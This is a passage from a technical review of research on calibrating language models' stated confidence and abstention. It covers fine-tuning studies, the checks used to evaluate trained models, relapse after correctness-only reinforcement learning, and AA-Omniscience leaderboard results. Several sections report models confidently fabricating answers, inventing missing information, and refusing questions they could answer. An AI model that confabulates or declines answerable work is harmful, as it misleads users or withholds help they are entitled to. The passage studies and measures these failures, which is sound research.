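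Even so, the model trained on entropy targets was no better than the Brier-trained one at separating right answers from wrong ones, with practically the same AUROC on GSM8K. The models differed in their overall level of confidence, which happened to be close to the actual accuracy on GSM8K for the entropy-trained model and far from it for the Brier-trained one. A single test set can't show whether the entropy-trained model's level would also suit medical or legal questions. Shuffling the confidence values among the answers, as Lee and Lee did, would show how much of its low ECE depends on matching confidence to individual answers.

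The Brier baseline may also have been weaker than it needed to be. Its ECE was 0.157 on the kind of questions it was trained on. Rewarding Doubt, which also scores only the confidence, reached an ECE of 0.023 on TriviaQA, though with a different model and the logarithmic scoring rule.

### From rating an answer to comparing two questions

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tests whether training carries over to a new task as well as to new subject areas. In the rating task, the model answers a question and states its confidence. In the comparison task, it picks which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly, then answers both. If both tasks draw on the same internal measure of uncertainty, training on one should improve performance on the other.

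They used supervised fine-tuning on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with labels based on self-consistency, which is how much a model's sampled answers to a question agree. For the rating task, they trained the model to state its actual accuracy on questions with the same level of agreement. For the comparison task, they labeled the question with higher agreement as the right choice.

The conversion step mainly improves calibration, which depends on the scale of the labels. When Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to state raw agreement instead, its ECE was 0.27 higher, because a model's answers agree with each other more often than they are right. Its AUROC hardly changed, because how well a model separates right answers from wrong ones depends on the order of the labels.

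The training questions came from GSM8K, TriviaQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. On new questions from these sources, rating training improved GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC by 0.17 on average and its ECE by 0.57, with no significant change in accuracy. The unfamiliar tests were TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MetaMedQA (clinical cases) and LegalBench (legal reasoning). The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC, then its ECE, when it rated its answers to these questions.

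| Training | TruthfulQA | MetaMedQA | LegalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.58 / 0.33 |
| Rating | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.20 |
| Comparison | 0.63 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.58 / 0.27 |
| Both | 0.76 / 0.13 | 0.79 / 0.15 | 0.66 / 0.15 |

Rating training carried over to new subjects, though the average gain in AUROC was only 0.05, less than a third of the gain on familiar ones. Calibration got worse on TruthfulQA, although discrimination improved.

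Training on one task did not carry over to the other. Models trained to compare questions became no better at rating their answers, and models trained to rate became no better at comparing, and by one measure slightly worse. Steyvers and colleagues had expected comparison training to leave ECE unchanged, since it includes no percentages. They were surprised that AUROC did not improve either, and they conclude that a model learns rating and comparing as separate routines.

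The same results may also occur because fine-tuning on one format of prompt and response has little influence on what the model does with another, even if both could draw on the same internal signal. Either way, a developer can't assume that a model trained to give percentages will also be good at, for example, deciding which of two questions to pass to a human expert.

Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks improved its ratings on the unfamiliar subjects by a further 0.03 in AUROC and 0.04 in ECE over rating training alone. It also improved comparisons, mostly on LegalBench. Llama 3.1 70B showed similar gains in rating, but its comparison score was 0.66, down from 0.69 with comparison training alone.

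Training on varied subjects also seems to help. Comparison training on a single source gave little or no improvement on the other two, and sometimes made performance worse, while training on all three carried over to questions about medicine and misconceptions. This may partly explain why RLCR did worse after training on mathematics alone.

### Which signal the confidence follows

The comparison experiment also gives a clue about what the models learned. GPT-4.1-mini improved much more at picking the question on which its sampled answers agreed than at picking the one it would get right. This is unsurprising because the labels came from agreement, but Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, found a similar result when the labels came from correctness.

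They trained ten openly available models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and arithmetic. The models gave no reasoning, so Yax and colleagues could read off the exact probability each model assigned to every option. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability of the correct option. Its consistency is high when most of the probability falls on one option, right or wrong:

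$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln M},$$

where $M$ is the number of options and $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities. For example, a model that gives 94% to one of four options and 2% to each of the others has a consistency of 0.79. If the favoured option is correct, its accuracy is 0.94. If it is wrong, its accuracy is 0.02 and its consistency is still 0.79.

The researchers trained the models along with a small added layer that estimates confidence from a model's internal state before it answers. They tested on whole topics kept out of the training set. On these topics, the models' stated confidence before training had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy, while the added layer's confidence after training had a correlation of 0.73. That looks like good transfer, although the two figures differ in how confidence was expressed as well as in whether the models had been trained.

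The average hides the fact that confidence followed the model's consistency more closely than its accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B, trained on some medical topics and tested on others, confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. Confidence was lowest where the model's choices were split between options, and high where it reliably chose the same option, whether right or wrong. The predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, even though the model's real accuracy was close to zero on many questions.

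In arithmetic the pattern reversed, with confidence correlating more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). The arithmetic topics are much more alike than the medical ones, so the test questions were close to those in training. Yax and colleagues measured how similar questions were in meaning and found more generally that confidence follows accuracy on questions close to the training ones and consistency on those further away. Models' confidence starts to follow consistency early in training, and this carries over to other datasets. It starts to follow accuracy later, and only on questions like those in training.

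This suggests why training may carry over well to one dataset and badly to another. Consistency helps detect scattered mistakes, because the wrong answers tend to vary, but it can't detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Such mistakes are the high-belief errors discussed earlier, and on unfamiliar subjects the model has no similar examples to learn from that would show its usual answer is wrong. Ni and colleagues' results fit this account, since agreement labels were almost as good as correctness labels on TriviaQA but barely better than chance on 2WikiMultihopQA.

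The account may not fully apply to RLCR. The models in this experiment judged questions without first reasoning or answering, and their training left them unable to answer questions at all. An RLCR model works through the question, then reviews its answer and writes down possible faults, so it may pick up signals that these models lacked. Comparing its stated confidence with how often its sampled answers agree, on datasets very different from its training data, would test this.

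## Checking a trained model for lost answers, empty hedging and relapse

Training carries over unevenly to new questions, so a developer has to test the trained model on questions like those its users will ask. The model may now refuse questions it could answer, or hedge as often when it is right as when it is wrong. Later training may also undo what the model learned. The tests for all three failures start from the same counts.

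### Counting right, wrong and abstained answers

1. Collect several hundred questions or more with known answers, and keep them out of training.
2. Put them to the model from before the training and to the trained model, with the same prompt, tools and reasoning settings.
3. Decide in advance how to count hedged answers and partly right ones.
4. Mark every response right, wrong or abstained, and compare the two models question by question.

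A small set of test questions gives only a rough estimate of a model's failure rate. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, reports a failure rate of 69% on one test of 110 questions, with a 95% interval from 60% to 77%.

Suppose a model answered all of 1,000 questions before training, 600 of them correctly, and the comparison comes out like this:

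| Before training | Right after | Wrong after | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 right | 510 | 20 | 70 |
| 400 wrong | 30 | 170 | 200 |

Errors fell from 400 to 190 and right answers from 600 to 540. The totals alone don't show that the model now declines 70 questions it used to get right. A few answers will change by chance, so it is worth running the original model twice to see how many change without training.

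Next, plot the share of given answers that are wrong against the share of questions answered. A model that states its confidence produces a whole curve, because each threshold lets through a different share of its answers. A model that only answers or abstains produces one point for each instruction or penalty. Two reference lines help in reading the plot. If a model withheld answers at random, its error rate would stay the same however few questions it answered. If it always withheld its wrong answers first, and could answer a share $A$ of the questions correctly, its error rate when answering a share $s$ would be

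$$\max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{A}{s}\right).$$

A useful model falls well below the first line and approaches the second.

A comparison that OpenAI published in September 2025 shows why the counts matter, though newer models have since replaced both of the models in it. Kalai and colleagues took the SimpleQA results from the GPT-5 system card, the document OpenAI published about the model's tests and risks. The card lists gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini. The last three rows follow from the first three.

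| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Share answered | 48% | 99% |
| Wrong among answers given | 54% | 76% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

As in the *Nature* comparison described earlier, o4-mini is slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes far more errors. If o4-mini had withheld answers at random until it answered only 48% of the questions, it would have got about 12% right and 36% wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, so it selected which questions to answer much better than chance. If it could have answered about 24% of the questions correctly, as o4-mini did, it withheld very few right answers. Even perfect selection would then leave 24 errors among 48 answers, a rate of 50%, so it could cut its errors much further only by answering fewer questions.

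OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates that about 3% of the dataset is itself in error, so a score difference of a point or two between very accurate models would mean little.

### Refusing questions the model can answer

A model can eliminate its errors by abstaining on every question, so developers can't take a drop in errors as evidence of better judgement until they check whether the model still gives the right answers it gave before. This check needs a known set of questions that the original model got right every time, for example in all ten samples, and an unknown set that it never got right. The two sets should be similar in topic, length, type of answer and how famous the subject is. If all the unknown questions were about obscure villages, a model could pass by refusing every question about a village.

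Let $U$ be the share of unknown questions that the trained model refuses and $K$ the share of known ones. Refusal is a two-level confidence score, and its AUROC is

$$\tfrac12\,(1+U-K).$$

A model that refuses everything has $U=K=1$ and scores 0.5, the same as one that refuses nothing. Cheang's refusal experiment, described earlier, scores 0.76 on errors that were easy to detect and 0.49 on errors that resembled recall.

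The on-device audit used a related design. It had 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about a property of something that doesn't exist, and 150 answerable questions as controls. The model declined 30.9% of the false-premise questions and 0.7% of the answerable ones, so its score is 0.65. Its main failure was inventing answers, which it did for 69.1% of the false-premise questions, 42.7 percentage points more than a comparable Gemma model.

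Some benchmarks report precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate, but precision depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model abstains on 90% of unknown questions and 5% of known ones. On a test where half the questions are unknown, 95% of its abstentions are appropriate. If only one question in twenty is unknown, as might happen in ordinary use, only 49% are appropriate and the rest are lost answers. A developer should therefore report $K$ itself.

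When $K$ is too high, the penalty for errors is probably too large or the training set has too few answerable questions of the kind the model now declines. A developer can lower the penalty or add such questions with their answers, then repeat the test. Rewording the refused questions also helps, since the rewordings that Kim and colleagues tried often produced a right answer.

### Hedging that does not vary with accuracy

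A hedge is empty if it appears as often on right answers as on wrong ones. The formula above also measures this if $U$ is the share of wrong answers that are hedged and $K$ is the share of right answers that are hedged. A model that adds "I could be mistaken" to every reply scores 0.5.

To check a model that states its confidence as a percentage, evaluators can group the test questions by how often the original model got them right in ten samples, then plot the trained model's average confidence for each group. The line should rise as accuracy rises. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* found confidence near 100% almost regardless of accuracy. A flat line at 50% would be the same failure, even though its ECE would usually be better.

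Reasoning models are harder to check because they write out their working before the final answer. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) used a second model to judge whether each response abstained. When the judge was also given the working, it detected more expressions of doubt, but more of the resulting "abstentions" were on questions that had an answer. The effect was strongest for models such as s1, whose training encourages long self-criticism and the word "Wait". This doubt is partly a habit of style, so an evaluator who counted it as abstention would overrate the model.

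Tests also differ in how they score hedged answers. AbstentionBench defines abstention broadly enough to include caveats, and its judge agreed with human labels 88% of the time. The AA-Omniscience test, discussed below, counts a response as not attempted only if it gives no answer. "Possibly 3 July, but I'm not certain" could therefore count as an abstention on AbstentionBench and as an error on AA-Omniscience.

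Flat confidence usually comes from the training data. The failed run of the Gemma 3 4B study, for example, had almost no low confidence labels. The developer can fix this by restoring questions the model gets wrong to the data and training with graded labels or a Brier-based reward. If a classifier reading the model's internal states can't separate right from wrong answers either, the developer needs a check from outside the model.

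### Relapse after reasoning training

After other post-training, developers often train the model on mathematics and code with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. If the model abstains less on the unknown set after this stage, that is a sign of relapse. Accuracy usually rises at the same time, so a report that gives only accuracy will miss the relapse.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer as asked. In one, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give for a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't say what the dog weighs. Other questions contain false premises, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. The most direct evidence on relapse comes from Tülu 3, a series of open models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. Fine-tuning and preference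 training generally made the models better at abstaining, though they abstained less on questions with missing context. The stage that rewarded only correctness then made abstention worse.

They also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average. This result is weaker evidence against the reward, because both models (DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1) learned by imitating another model's written reasoning rather than from a reward of their own. It does show that training on examples can pass on the loss of abstention. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. It sometimes invented the missing information and used it to solve the problem.

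*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models have an internal signal that a problem can't be solved but still fail to abstain. If so, the training doesn't remove the signal, and a reward could teach the model to abstain when the signal is present.

In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers. In every prompt, they asked the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct went from declining 30% of unanswerable word problems before training to declining 8% afterward. They then replaced 10% of the training problems with versions that another model had made unsolvable, for example by deleting a key quantity, and gave a reward of 1 for "I don't know" on those problems only. Each cell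 in the table shows the result of ordinary training, then the result with 10% unsolvable problems.

| Model | Declined, unanswerable maths | Declined, unanswerable factual | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% / 81% | 1% / 94% | 90% / 88% | 55% / 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% / 85% | 9% / 99% | 90% / 85% | 57% / 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% / 79% | 1% / 70% | 83% / 79% | 15% / 12% |
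| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% / 4% | 16% / 35% | 80% / 80% | 57% / 47% |

A small addition made three of the four models abstain again, but it lowered scores by 2 to 5 points on easy problems and somewhat more on AMC 2023, a set of only 40 competition problems. The smallest model learned to abstain only when the share was raised to 30%.

The reward explains both the cost and a limit of the method. Let $u$ be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, as far as the model can detect, and $q$ the chance that its answer is right if the problem is sound. Answering earns $(1-u)q$ on average and declining earns $u$, so answering is better only if

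$$q > \frac{u}{1-u}.$$

If a model can't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones and 10% are unanswerable, answering is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 11%. The threshold rises to 43% when 30% are unanswerable, and at 50% the model should decline everything. The models could mostly tell the difference, but their accuracy on answerable problems still dropped as the share of unanswerable ones rose. For Qwen2.5-7B, it fell from about 55% to 45% when half the problems were unanswerable.

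For a plainly sound question, $u$ is 0, and the model should guess however small its chance of being right. The method therefore gives the model no reason to admit ignorance of a fact that exists, such as someone's birthday. Shi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that their models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, citing the factual column. The questions in that column are ones nobody can answer, such as where all aliens live, and the answerable test questions were all mathematics. A model that had learned to decline anything other than a mathematics problem would get the same scores. Testing the models on answerable factual questions would show whether they had learned this instead.

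Neither study gave correctness-only training to a model already trained with a calibration reward, so how quickly the effects of that reward would wear off remains unmeasured. The sensible precaution is to keep a reward for abstention or calibration in every later stage, include both unanswerable questions and answerable ones whose answers the model doesn't know, and repeat the matched test on each new version. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a system prompt describing when to abstain also helps, without causing many more unwarranted refusals.

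### Sorting the wrong answers

Two models with the same accuracy can behave very differently. *The Character of Confabulation* (2026) opens with the example of one model that refuses two-thirds of its questions and another that fabricates answers to two-thirds. Counting refusals and fabrications separately is enough to distinguish these two, but the study also subdivides the fabrications.

It borrows the division from a 1987 study by Kopelman of patients with Korsakoff's syndrome or Alzheimer's disease. Spontaneous confabulations were confident, elaborate and coherent, while provoked ones were brief wrong answers to direct questions. The 2026 study translates this into three measurements:

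- how spread out the model's token probabilities are, as a sign of how confidently it delivers the answer;
- how much the answer elaborates;
- the gap between the confidence it reports and its actual confidence.

The experiment compared one small model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with reasoning on and off, using 200 responses to TriviaQA questions. With reasoning off, it refused 69% of the questions and got 3% right. With reasoning on, it attempted all of them, got 17% right and confabulated on 66% (29 points spontaneous and 37 provoked). The model was more accurate with reasoning on, but if each error lost a point, it would score higher with reasoning off, at −25 or better compared with −49 or worse.

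The accuracies differ, so the experiment doesn't demonstrate the equal-accuracy case in its opening example. The clinical labels also fit loosely, because every response answered a direct question and would therefore count as provoked in Kopelman's sense. On 50 responses, the automatic categories agreed with hand labels at 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good enough to check whether the errors left after training are short slips or long, persuasive inventions, which readers are less likely to question.

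### Deployed models on AA-Omniscience

The most current public figures for models already on the market come from AA-Omniscience, a test run by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models answer without search and are told to abstain unless they are confident. The score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

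The test also reports a "hallucination rate" whose name is easy to misread. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, where the rest are abstentions and partly right answers. With accuracy $A$ and hallucination rate $H$,

$$\text{score} = 100\,[A - H(1-A)].$$

*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. That can't be right, because it reports 54% accuracy and a rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and right and wrong answers can't add up to more than 100% of all answers.

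The table combines figures from that article, from Jackson and colleagues, from bb.lv's *GPT-5.5 at the Top of the AI Rankings* (2026) and from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some entries are approximate because figures missing from these sources were calculated with the formula. Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with earlier ones.

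| Model | Version | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1 | 54% | 88% | 40% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 43% | 58% | 33% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 46 |
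| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 1.1 | 59% | 11% | 5% | 54 |

Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score in November 2026, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 48. Carbon gets fewer questions right than Fable 5.1 but makes less than a quarter as many errors, so strong reasoning models don't have to answer every question. Gemini 4 Argon has a lower hallucination rate than Carbon, at 4%, although Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate. Argon scored below the top three, so it got no more than about 48% of questions right. These standings predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, which TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates to 17 and 18 November.

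A low hallucination rate needs to be read alongside the share of questions the model answered. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest hallucination rate on version 1, at 1%. MiniCPM5-1B is a very small model, and a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. The overall score has a similar weakness, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. A model that refused every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in their first test.

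### What the scores reveal about training

These results can't show that calibration training improved any of the models. GPT-5.5 scored about 30 points higher than GPT-5, but the whole gain came from knowing more. Its hallucination rate was higher, and it abstained slightly less often on questions it couldn't answer. Successive models also differ in size, data and reasoning effort, and a model may abstain more simply because it follows the test's instruction better. To isolate the effect of the training, one would have to compare two versions of one model that differ only in the reward, as in the experiments described earlier.

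Developers publish little that would fill the gap. Kalai and colleagues write that OpenAI's latest models have lower hallucination rates, but do not name the training that lowered them. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November 2026 system card, thezvi found no meaningful change from earlier cards in the training summary. According to the same card, Mythos 5.2 overestimated the novelty of small variations on existing research. This is a calibration failure in judgement, which a factual quiz would not detect.

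System cards also use "over-refusal" in another sense. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model rarely over-refused, meaning that it rarely refused harmless requests that it might have mistaken for dangerous ones. A model can do well on that measure and still decline many factual questions it could answer.

Major benchmarks have begun to credit abstention, but only in part. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues argued that adding a few hallucination tests would not be enough while the main benchmarks still penalised uncertainty. Artificial Analysis has since added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall ranking. In September 2026, AA-Omniscience was one of the index's ten components and the only one described as a test of hallucination. Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark, Harvey LAB-AA. Under a rule in its latest version, work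 containing a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion, but the rule doesn't reward a model for admitting what it doesn't know.
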